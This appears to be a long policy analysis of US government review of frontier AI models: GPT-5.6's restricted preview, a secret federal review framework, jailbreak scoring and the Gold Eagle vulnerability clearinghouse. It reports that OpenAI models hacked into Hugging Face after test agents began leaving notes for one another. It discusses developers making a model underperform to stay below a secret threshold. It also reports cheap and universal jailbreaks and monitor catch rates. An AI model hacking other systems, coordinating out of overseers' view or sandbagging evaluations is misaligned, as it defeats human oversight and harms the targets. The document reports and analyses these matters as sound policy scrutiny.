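Amazon, Google and Microsoft bring long experience of rating software flaws, but the scale will also apply to their own models and to the Anthropic models they sell. A strict scale that hurts a rival could hurt them a month later, so they have some reason to be fair to Anthropic but less reason to be strict with the industry as a whole.

Google's position shows the difficulty, because it is helping to decide how serious jailbreaks are while one of its own models can be jailbroken cheaply. In July, FAR.AI tested how much it would cost an attacker to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 could each be jailbroken for under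 $300.

The capability criterion could also reward carelessness, because it compares a jailbroken model with whatever is already widely available, including other AI models. If those include models with weak safeguards, each one that goes on sale lowers the score of similar jailbreaks in other models. The lower score would be accurate, since the attacker gains nothing new, but it would hide that several companies had made the same help available.

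Resilient Cyber compared the arrangement to software vendors maintaining their own system for scoring vulnerabilities. It suggested moving the scale to a neutral organisation such as OWASP, a security non-profit that is developing a broader scoring system for AI. Resilient Cyber's author disclosed being a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from NIST, the NSA and CISA, as well as Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the companies' influence but not remove it.

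Who assigns the scores may matter more than how the scale is worded. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to outside testers but dispute how severe a finding is and decide alone when to fix it. A better-worded scale would not change that if the developer still did the scoring. CAISI already tests models from five companies and could run the same requests on all of them, which is the comparison needed to measure capability gain.

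## GPT-5.6 and customers approved by officials

While Fable 5 was still offline, the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, The Information reported on Thursday, 25 June 2026. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office. It was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. However, it was the second such request if Kevin Hassett was right that Anthropic had agreed in April to hold back Mythos until officials were ready.

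### From briefings to a restricted launch

OpenAI had been talking to officials about the model for about a month. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, visited the White House on 3 June, the day after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews. OpenAI executive Chris Lehane told Politico that the company liked the order but wanted CAISI to run the evaluations, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. OpenAI also proposed making federal testing of the most capable models mandatory without letting regulators decide whether a model could be released, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). Three weeks later OpenAI got nearly the reverse, because testing was officially optional but officials had a say in who could use the model.

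OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the launch, but not that the government would approve each customer or limit the number to around 20, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

Altman told his staff about the limited preview on Wednesday, 24 June. Gizmodo reported that he also spoke that day to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who advised against even a staggered launch until other agencies had signed off. Lutnick evidently considered an agreement with two White House offices insufficient. The preview went ahead two days later, and no report says which other agencies, if any, signed off in the meantime.

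A source told Axios that the government had intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. The evidence for that capability is mixed. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* describes Sol, the strongest of the three GPT-5.6 models, as competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on browser flaws. But the security company Irregular, which tested Sol for OpenAI, found its hacking ability equal to or slightly above that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale.

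The restriction also covered the two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. Luna did worse than GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's own hacking puzzles, so on that measure officials were restricting a weaker model than one anybody could buy. They may have wanted time to check this result themselves, or they may have treated the three models as one product.

### How approval "customer by customer" worked

In a memo on Thursday, Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview. OpenAI's public announcement the next day used milder wording, describing a small group of trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government". This could mean that OpenAI had merely told officials the partners' names.

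At a briefing that Friday, OpenAI executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, according to Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. They said they could not share details of how the White House was approving the names. It is unclear whether they did not know or were not free to say.

Nobody has publicly identified the official or agency that made the decisions. ONCD and the science office had asked for the limits, but Lutnick wanted a wider group to agree. According to a CNN report republished by Hiru News, AI companies were confused about who was in charge because the request to OpenAI came from the White House and the order to Anthropic came from the Commerce Department.

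The government published no criteria for approving customers and no way to appeal, as critics pointed out in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026). OpenAI did not disclose the partners' names or what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. Without the list, outsiders cannot tell what officials' main aim was. Approving many software maintainers and hospitals would suggest that officials wanted to give defenders a head start, while rejecting mainly companies with foreign owners would suggest that they were worried about China.

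Suppose a security firm that protects water plants applied for the preview, and officials objected because its parent company is Canadian. OpenAI could tell the firm that it was not on the list, but might not know why. The firm would not know which office to write to, or whether it would help to sell a stake or keep its foreign staff away from the model.

Some outsiders had been using GPT-5.6 long before officials saw a list of customers. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, one software executive said he had tested it "for months", and another said he had lost access at some point. The second executive did not say why. If the government's request was the reason, some users lost the model during the preview while others had to wait longer for it.

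OpenAI planned to add more customers in the following week, including some abroad. On 7 July it announced a general release for Thursday, 9 July, and said it was "expanding preview access globally now", according to Engadget's *OpenAI gets permission to roll out GPT-5.6 to the public*. It did not say whether officials had checked the last customers added.

### Amazon's part in the preview

Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reported that customers could get access to the restricted model through Amazon's Bedrock platform, though OpenAI's announcement mentioned only its own API and Codex, its coding tool. Bedrock had only recently added OpenAI's frontier models, having previously offered only the company's open-weight ones. The frontier models had gone on general sale there about a month after OpenAI revised its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, according to InfoQ (2026), and more than 100,000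 organisations already used the platform. About two weeks after Andy Jassy's warning about Fable 5, Amazon was preparing to sell a competing model under restrictions that officials had requested.

Amazon normally wants as many Bedrock customers as possible to use a new model. When access depends on a list, it has to block the model for everyone and then open it for particular accounts. Neither Amazon nor OpenAI has described how they did this in June, but Amazon's instructions for a later restricted model, GPT-5.6 Cyber, are a good indication. According to AWS's *Daybreak Red*, a customer first has to join Trusted Access for Cyber, OpenAI's programme for vetted security specialists. Once OpenAI approves, the customer asks its Amazon account team to open access. OpenAI therefore decides who gets access, and in June the government's feedback would have come before that decision.

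The list presumably named organisations, while a cloud provider sells to accounts. A large bank may have hundreds of accounts, some belonging to foreign subsidiaries or used by contractors, and somebody has to decide which of them the approval covers. A partner might also build GPT-5.6 into its own product, so that its customers use the model without appearing on any list. OpenAI lets such partners label each request with an identifier for the person behind it, but describes this as optional.

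If officials withdrew their approval of a customer, OpenAI and Amazon would both have to end its access, or the customer could keep using the model through the other company. Amazon would therefore need to receive every change to the list of approved customers promptly, although the agreement was between OpenAI and the government.

### What changed before the general release

CAISI tested GPT-5.6 during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, a source told Axios. On the day of the release, Altman told CNBC that officials had flagged concerns and that "we made many changes through the process", according to The Star's *OpenAI to launch GPT-5.6 after making 'many changes'* (2026). He did not list the changes. He described the exchange as collaborative and called the government's technical abilities "impressive".

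At each stage, OpenAI published a system card, a report on the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Comparing the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives some clues.

| Subject | Preview, 26 June | General release, 9 July |
|---|---|---|
| Strictness of Sol's hacking safeguards | No comparison with earlier models | Block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models |
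| Share of risky hacking cases the monitoring system caught in tests | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| When a safeguard blocks a harmless request | Warns that this may happen | Users can easily retry on a weaker model |
| Trusted Access for Cyber | Identity checks | Also stronger account security, and steps to restrict "high-risk entities" and "high-risk jurisdictions" |
| Tests by Britain's AI Security Institute | Not reported | Universal jailbreaks in every round |

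The tenfold figure compares Sol with earlier models, not with the preview, so some or all of the tightening may have happened before 26 June. The monitoring system's catch rate hardly changed. If OpenAI made large changes to the safeguards in those two weeks, they were probably in other parts of the system, or in how readily it blocks doubtful requests. The limits on risky entities and countries best fit the government's worries about foreign access, but OpenAI did not attribute them to officials.

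Some of the changes would have come anyway. Four private companies had been attacking the safeguards since 3 June, and OpenAI had already planned to continue human testing through the preview. Altman gives the government more credit than can be confirmed from the documents. The final card's sections on outside hacking tests include no CAISI result, although the card for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.5, had a section on one. CAISI was under orders not to publish, which may explain the omission.

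The British results are awkward for the American government. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. OpenAI worked to block the specific techniques before launch, but the institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones. Its testers had information a real attacker would lack, including the exact wording of the safeguard policies. Even so, these bypasses were broader than the one Amazon had found in Fable 5, and GPT-5.6 still went on sale on schedule. OpenAI's cooperation seems to have helped a lot, which fits officials' earlier complaints about Anthropic's manner.

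### Whether OpenAI could have refused

OpenAI described its decision as voluntary, but wrote in its announcement that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI said it accepted the limits as the "strongest path" to a wide release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

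The White House denied approving anything. After Axios reported on 7 July that OpenAI had received a "green light", an official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies" and pointed out that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

Other people involved used words that implied permission. Altman had written of the government "approving access". A source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that the relevant agencies had "tested and approved" GPT-5.6, and Lutnick had used the word "approve" about Fable 5. *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026) reported that Lutnick's department had cleared the release.

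The White House was probably right legally. Nobody has reported a licence, a written order or a penalty in OpenAI's case. Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released updated models in the same week, and nobody has reported that officials asked either company to wait. However, their models may not have been capable enough to worry the government, and a licensing system with a capability threshold would also exempt weaker models.

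Critics thought the legal form mattered less than the effect. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had told Fortune that the government was turning existing powers into "a backdoor licensing regime". His description fits the export directive better than the GPT-5.6 case, in which officials apparently used no legal power. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, called the system in place since Mythos an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules or public transparency. This fits GPT-5.6 well, because OpenAI held back a finished product, officials vetted its customers, and the wide release followed government tests.

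Refusing the request could have led to a shutdown of unknown length, which would have been much worse for OpenAI than a two-week delay. When the request became public, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for nearly two weeks because of the export directive. Lutnick had signed the directive letter and was now advising Altman to wait. There are no reports that he mentioned export controls, but he did not have to for Altman to think of them.

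The government is also a customer, and the Pentagon had already shown with its "supply chain risk" label that it could punish an AI developer through procurement. In May, ONCD was working on a framework that would require the Pentagon to test models for safety before federal, state or local governments used them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Such a rule would let officials keep a model out of the public sector without requiring a license for its release. Axios also reported that the developers were cooperating partly to avoid "more draconian steps".

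OpenAI did have some room to resist. David Sacks, who had defended the shutdown of Fable 5 two weeks earlier, warned that restricting access to the best American models would undercut Trump's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). An administration divided on the question might have hesitated to punish a second developer. OpenAI also gained more testing and a part in designing the permanent process, so pressure was not its only reason to agree. Still, its consent is poor evidence that it felt free to say no, and the request is best described as one it could not safely refuse.

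The text of the request would help show how much pressure there was, particularly if it included a deadline or a consequence. The customer list, with the government's comments, would also help. If OpenAI dropped every company officials objected to, it was treating their feedback as a decision. The feedback would have been advice if OpenAI had given a company access despite their objections and faced no consequences. OpenAI's internal plans for the release date would show how much of the delay was due to the government.

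Better evidence than any of these would be a case in which a developer with a model as capable as Mythos declined the customer review, launched on its own date, and kept both its freedom to export and its federal contracts. The closest case so far is Anthropic's unapproved additions to Project Glasswing. Export controls followed within weeks, though only after a warning from Amazon. The case therefore does not prove that officials punish companies for acting without approval, but Altman still had good reason not to do the same.

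## The unpublished federal framework for reviewing models

OpenAI accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. That process is based on section 3 of Executive Order 14409, which gave officials 60 days from 2 June 2026 to produce a benchmark and a framework. The benchmark is a set of tests that measure how well a model can hack. The framework covers how a developer submits a model for testing, what officials may do with it and who gets it next. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework, and the White House has kept both from the public.

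### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3(a) of the White House order makes Treasury, the NSA and CISA jointly responsible for the benchmark. They must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department, through NIST. The tests cover only "advanced cyber capabilities", so they would miss a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

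The agencies also set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials. That phrase is ambiguous because it follows a clause about where the threshold should lie, so the director might only set the threshold and leave others to apply it. The usual reading is that the director does both, which is also more practical, since the order names nobody else to judge individual models.

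Officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's result but has no right to it. A commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* objected that most staff at the AI companies have no security clearance, so the people who build the models may not be allowed to see the government's assessments of those models.

*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the benchmark provides the basis a mandatory system would need, even though the same section of the order says it does not create one. This is true of the measurement, because any licensing law needs a threshold and the NSA will already have set one. But a classified threshold would make it difficult for a company refused a licence to challenge the decision in court.

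### What a developer can volunteer for

Under Section 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners that get the model early.

The order places the 30 days of access before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", although news reports usually describe it as a period before release. The public gets a model after the partners do, and the order sets no length for the partners' stage, so a developer that used the whole procedure could wait much longer than 30 days between handing over a model and selling it. Anthropic's first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for at least nine weeks before the public could buy Fable 5.

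The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The order leaves their content to the framework. The requirements mostly protect the developer. An agency employee who copied a model's weights could destroy much of the company's value, and a careless remark to a rival could reveal a launch date. The requirement on use may be the hardest to agree on, because the NSA wants new models for its own work as well as for testing. A strict rule would let the agency measure how well a model breaks into foreign networks but forbid it to use the model for break-ins.

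### The bar on mandatory licences

Section 3(c) provides that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. However, section 5 preserves departments' powers under other laws, such as the export powers the Commerce Department used against Anthropic ten days later.

The bar was also a smaller concession than it looks. Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory scheme without a new law from Congress or an existing one to rely on, and the order invokes no existing law. Developers can still cite the bar when an official's request begins to sound like a command.

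Developers cannot enforce it, however, because under Section 5 the order gives nobody a right to sue the government. If officials held a model for 45 days, or told a competitor about it, the developer would need another legal basis for a claim, such as a contract or trade secret law.

### From 90 days to 30

On 19 May, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Reflection AI on a planned order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). Trump could have signed it that Thursday but rejected the draft as too regulatory.

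The May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) by BGR, a Washington lobbying firm. The signed order allows 30. BGR found only one other notable change, which is that the lead agencies must also consult the Commerce Secretary on the framework's design.

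The cut to 30 days is a fairly large concession for a developer, though the commentary in *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing* called it very small. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind an American one in hacking. A 90-day wait would use up about three-quarters of such a lead, and a 30-day wait about a quarter. The government loses less, since CAISI assessed GLM-5.2 in 22 days. But slow tests become harder, such as running a model against a well-defended system for several weeks to see whether it finds anything new.

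### How officials and companies drafted the framework

The order told officials to design the framework "with AI developers". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before the 1 August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Sources told Axios that industry sent the draft back with edits. Nobody has published the edits, so outsiders cannot tell which rules the companies asked for.

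On Monday, 3 August, a White House official announced that the framework was complete. The official would not describe its contents but said the administration was talking to "many more" companies than those three. The next day, officials presented the text at staff-level meetings with a wider group. They did not let anyone scan or photograph it, so the companies that are supposed to follow the framework have to rely largely on memory.

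Reporters learned who attended from people familiar with the meetings. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) listed Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and various smaller companies. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) and the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) included Google. One of Nolan's sources said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself. The smaller companies may have attended a different session.

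So at least two of the three big cloud providers, Microsoft and Google, attended. None of these lists names Amazon. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also leaves Amazon out of its list of companies that know the details. The lists are incomplete, so Amazon may have attended without being named, as it may have joined Vice President Vance's call in the spring. As a reseller, Amazon would have to withhold a model under review from its customers. If it was absent, it has to learn the rules for doing so from Anthropic or OpenAI.

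The August text may not have been final. Forlini wrote that the companies had reviewed a current draft, while Axios' sources described a final copy. Officials also told the companies that they would hold a public event later in August to promote the framework, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The White House did not answer Semafor's questions about the event or its reasons for keeping the text private.

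### What has leaked

Everything known about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people who attended the meetings or heard about them. Because they had no copies, their accounts are more reliable about the subjects it covers than about its exact wording.

The best-supported leaked detail is that the framework covers only closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Axios reported this on 4 August, adding that the framework expressly does not restrict open models after their release. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. According to the Daily Signal, officials told the companies that they were considering whether to include open models later.

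Nolan described fears that the exemption might help developers of open models catch up, because they would face fewer hurdles, and opposite fears that it might hurt them, because customers might prefer a closed model that appears to have government approval. She also noted that it leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. Alibaba and DeepSeek were very unlikely to volunteer their models for an NSA review anyway, so the exemption matters mainly to American developers of open models, including Nvidia, whose staff attended the meetings. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump and Commerce Secretary Lutnick the week before, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The timing suggests that he raised the subject, but no report confirms it.

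The framework reportedly defines a covered model as one that is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but it doesn't define state-of-the-art capabilities or national security risks. A source told Axios that the government was in effect telling developers "you know what I mean". This definition is looser than the one in the order, which covers a model if it exceeds a measured threshold for hacking. It may also be broader, since a national security risk could be biological. Perhaps companies are meant to use the loose definition to decide when to approach the government, which then uses the classified benchmark to decide whether the model is covered. That procedure would make sense, but no source has described it.

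Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives the most accurate results because its abilities and safeguards will hardly change before customers get it. But a late review leaves the developer the least time to fix a serious problem, and officials learn nothing about what the model did inside the company before then. Models' behavior inside companies has become a pressing concern. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI's researchers later traced the incident to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review shortly before release would have come too late to catch this.

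The framework also lacks a process for companies to report such incidents to the public, sources told Axios. No source has ruled out a requirement to report them privately to officials.

Axios also reported that a model under review must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of everyone who uses it, and that "employees would be limited from accessing models". It did not specify whose employees. Nolan took the phrase to mean the developer's own staff, which would significantly restrict companies whose engineers use unreleased models every day to write code. The phrase could equally mean government employees, since the order asks for protection against insiders during the government's access. Nolan credited Axios for this detail, so it has less support than the exemption for open models.

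### An invented model in the review

Suppose Alder, an invented company in Denver, has almost finished a closed model that is very good at finding software flaws. The dates below are also invented, except for the 30-day maximum.

| Day | Step | Basis for the step | Rule unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder asks whether its model is covered | Order | Which office to ask |
| 3 | Officials run the benchmark | Order | Who runs it, and for how long |
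| 10 | The NSA's director finds the model covered | Order | The threshold; whether Alder gets its score or any reasons |
| 14 | Alder gives officials a near-final version, kept in a high-security environment | Order and leaks | Who runs the environment; whether Alder must hand over the weights |
| 15 | Limits on staff access begin, with logs | Leaks | Whose staff; whether Alder may keep using its own copies |
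| 24 | Testers find a jailbreak | None | Whether they must tell Alder, and how much |
| 30 | Alder submits a version with a better filter | None | Whether the 30 days start again |
| 36 | Alder and officials choose trusted partners | Order | The criteria; who decides if they disagree; whether foreign organisations qualify |
| 44 | The government's 30 days end and the partners get the model | Order | What happens if officials still object |
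| 74 | Alder puts the model on general sale | Order, which creates no mandatory licence | How long the partners' stage should last |

Every step has at least one unknown rule, and some of these rules would change how Alder behaves. If a new version restarts the 30 days, the partners get the model on day 60 instead of day 44. Alder would then have a reason to delay fixing the jailbreak until the review ends, or to fix it without telling the testers which version they have. If the period does not restart, officials have only 14 days to test the new filter, and Alder has a reason to submit it as soon as possible. The framework may already include a rule that settles this.

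The end of the review is just as uncertain. Suppose officials tell Alder on day 43 that the model is still too dangerous for its partners. The order gives officials no power to stop Alder from sharing the model with them, but after the export directive Alder would probably wait.

Alder would also need to know which of its cloud provider's staff counted as having access, since the engineers who maintain the servers may be able to reach the model even if they don't use it. A rule that let only Alder's and the government's staff access the servers might be impossible to follow if Alder rents them, but ignoring the provider's engineers would leave a gap in the protection against insiders.

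### Which models have gone through it

OpenAI is the only developer known to have used the review since August, for GPT-6 Astra. Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026) that the administration had examined the model. He called the review a "productive process" and said it was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

On 7 August, three days after the White House meeting, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is a level in OpenAI's own safety rules. The company slowed the model's development to strengthen its safeguards. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating. Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and built working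 attacks from them. The NSA's director has not announced whether Astra also exceeded the government's threshold, but it would be surprising if it did not.

OpenAI released Astra to business customers in its Daybreak security programme on 3 September, exactly 30 days after the White House meeting. OpenAI was still changing the safeguards for most of that time, so officials may have had a near-final version for less than 30 days, or started with a version further from release than they had asked for. Alternatively, the review may have begun before the framework was complete.

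OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the government had asked for no changes, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Two months earlier, Altman had spoken of many changes to GPT-5.6. Astra may have needed fewer. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the commentary *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* doubts that the government's testers understand what they are dealing with. Officials have not described their tests, so Brockman's remark could reflect either a thorough review that found nothing or a shallow one. He also called the review the "standard testing process together with the government", which could partly refer to CAISI's usual tests.

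The public learned of the review from interviews. Neither *Path to Astra* nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, mentions it, though both discuss other safety testing at length.

There seems to be no public confirmation that Anthropic took Claude Opus 5.5 or Fable 5.2 through the framework. DW reported that the conditions on which Lutnick lifted the export controls also covered "future models", so officials probably saw both models in some form. Those conditions gave Anthropic a stronger reason than the framework did to show officials its models.

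It is also unclear whether Google submitted Gemini 4. According to Forlini, Google gave the government a smaller model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before its release in July, so the company was already sharing models when it commented on the draft framework. This doesn't show whether the two companies followed the steps in the August text, because they could have given the government access under their agreements with CAISI instead.

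### The case for secrecy

The case for secrecy is strongest for the benchmark. A published test would show attackers which abilities the government considers most dangerous, and it might contain unrepaired flaws. It would also stop working once models had learned the answers.

A government that published its test questions would have to replace them constantly, because new models could see the answers in training. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview had scored 57%. OpenAI worried that Astra had already seen some of the answers, so it built an internal version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI needed questions Astra could not have seen to be confident in that result.

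Keeping the threshold secret is also defensible, because a developer that knew the exact score might train its model to finish just below it or limit the model's performance during the test. But a developer that does not know the threshold cannot plan for a review that might delay its launch by a month. Officials could reduce this problem by privately giving companies an early estimate, which the order allows.

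These reasons hardly apply to the framework, which mostly consists of deadlines, definitions and rules about access. Some parts might help someone steal a model. A foreign intelligence service would like to know where an unreleased model is during those 30 days and who can open it. The partners' names might also point hackers towards organisations that hold a valuable model. But officials could remove these few details and publish the rest.

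The White House has not made this argument. An official quoted in Axios defended the decision by saying that just because something is unclassified does not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The official thereby admitted that no secrecy law keeps the framework from the public. Officials may want to be able to change the rules quickly or to avoid a public argument over each clause, which would make their work easier but has little to do with security.

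### The case for publication

By September a coalition of left and right had asked for the framework to be published, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling". Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter AI rules, wrote, "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who is usually wary of regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach.

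Companies that were not briefed have the most practical complaint. People in the industry told Semafor that these companies might not volunteer for a review they know too little about. Defenders of the framework could fairly answer, for now, that it covers only the most advanced models and that nearly everyone who makes one was briefed. But a company that expects to reach the frontier in a year has to decide soon how to store its models and log access to them, without knowing the rules that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can already build their systems around. The secrecy also affects organisations that will never train a model, such as a water utility that wants early access as a trusted partner but cannot find out how to qualify.

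Another objection is that nobody can check whether officials treat companies alike. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, officials secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election but refuse the Democratic National Committee. In the other, they hold back one company's model while letting through a rival's in which the president's family has invested. There is no evidence that anything like this has happened, and the think tank firmly opposes the administration, but secrecy makes such favoritism possible. If officials gave one developer 10 days and another 30, only the officials would know unless the two companies told each other, which competitors have good reasons not to do.

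Publishing the framework would let journalists, Congress and rival companies compare officials' conduct with it, but would not by itself prevent favouritism, because officials could still apply it unfairly. Several senators have written to the administration for information about the framework, according to the Center for American Progress. On the day of the August meeting, Senate Democrats were already complaining about "unpredictable" governance of AI (Gioino, 2026, *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance*).

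The White House had not released the framework's text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

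The better policy would be to keep the benchmark's questions secret but publish the procedure, just as examiners keep exam questions secret but announce the date, the rules and how to appeal. Publication would help even the companies that were present, because they have no copy to check and two of them could easily remember the same clause differently.

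## The clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI

The August framework governs access to new models, and Executive Order 14409 also provides for sharing the software flaws people use them to find. Section 2(d) of the order gave Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, is supposed to keep teams from scanning the same software twice, find and confirm flaws, and get the most dangerous ones patched first.

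Without coordination through the clearinghouse, hundreds of organisations with similar models will search the same popular programs for flaws. A volunteer who maintains one of those programs may receive five reports of the same flaw in a week, mixed in with false alarms.

### Gold Eagle and its members

The clearinghouse was due by 2 July (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The White House launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July (K&L Gates, *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*, 2026). Some August coverage made it sound new because CISA published a fact sheet about it on 14 August.

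Gold Eagle is the name of both the joint programme and the software that takes in reports, checks them and removes duplicates. Some reports then qualify for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells a program's maker privately and the details are published later, ideally with a fix. These reports open a case in an older system called VINCE, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). Carnegie Mellon University had run VINCE since 2020, but on 17 September CISA launched a replacement, VINCE-NT, which it hosts itself, according to *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026).

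Treasury houses the programme, but the administration did not say at the launch which agency would run it day to day, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who had reviewed Amazon's report on Fable 5, objected to Treasury's role. She said in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) that this work depends on trust, and that researchers and software makers have built that trust with CISA and Carnegie Mellon over decades but not with Treasury.

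The government has not published a list of the clearinghouse's members. The White House (2026) credited open-source partners and infrastructure companies in its launch announcement but did not name any. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Anthropic has said it would take part. WaterISAC, which American water utilities use to share security warnings, wrote in *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Clearinghouse for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* that it was involved and that its members could apply by email to join directly.

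Amazon, Microsoft and Google are not publicly known to have joined the clearinghouse. It would be odd if all three had stayed out, since they already had access to Mythos through Project Glasswing and run much of the software in question. Microsoft supports Akrites, a similar programme that the Linux Foundation set up for open-source software.

### One flaw from discovery to publication

The government has not described how any particular flaw went through Gold Eagle, but the published steps are clear enough to trace a hypothetical one. In this example, a bank's engineers use Mythos to examine an open-source library that unpacks compressed files. The model finds that a specially made file can make the library run an attacker's code.

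At first only the engineers know about the flaw, though Anthropic or the bank's cloud provider may have a record of the session. The engineers can report the flaw directly to the library's maintainers, as most people who find flaws will probably continue to do. If they do, it may never reach Gold Eagle.

If they choose Gold Eagle, its software and staff check that the flaw is real and new. A team of industry and government engineers then ranks it and helps repair it, a senior official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Some of the team may therefore work for the bank's competitors or suppliers. Officials have not said who is on the team or what confidentiality rules its members accept. In July, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a system to pass on flaws without leaks.

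CISA then opens a case and brings in the maintainers. The *Vulnerability Reporting Form* of the CERT Coordination Center, the Carnegie Mellon team behind the older system, gives an idea of what they see. The finder provides a technical description and, if possible, a proof of concept. The finder can use a pseudonym, and the form has one box for comments that the software's maker will not see.

While the maintainers write a patch, they may also need to warn companies whose products contain the library. Warning more companies means more products will be ready when the patch is released, but it also raises the risk of a leak.

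Finally, CISA publishes an advisory, and the flaw gets a number in the CVE list, the public catalogue of software flaws. Attackers can then compare the old and new versions of the library to see what changed. According to Cybersecurity Dive, they can use AI to write an exploit within minutes, so users are exposed until they install the patch.

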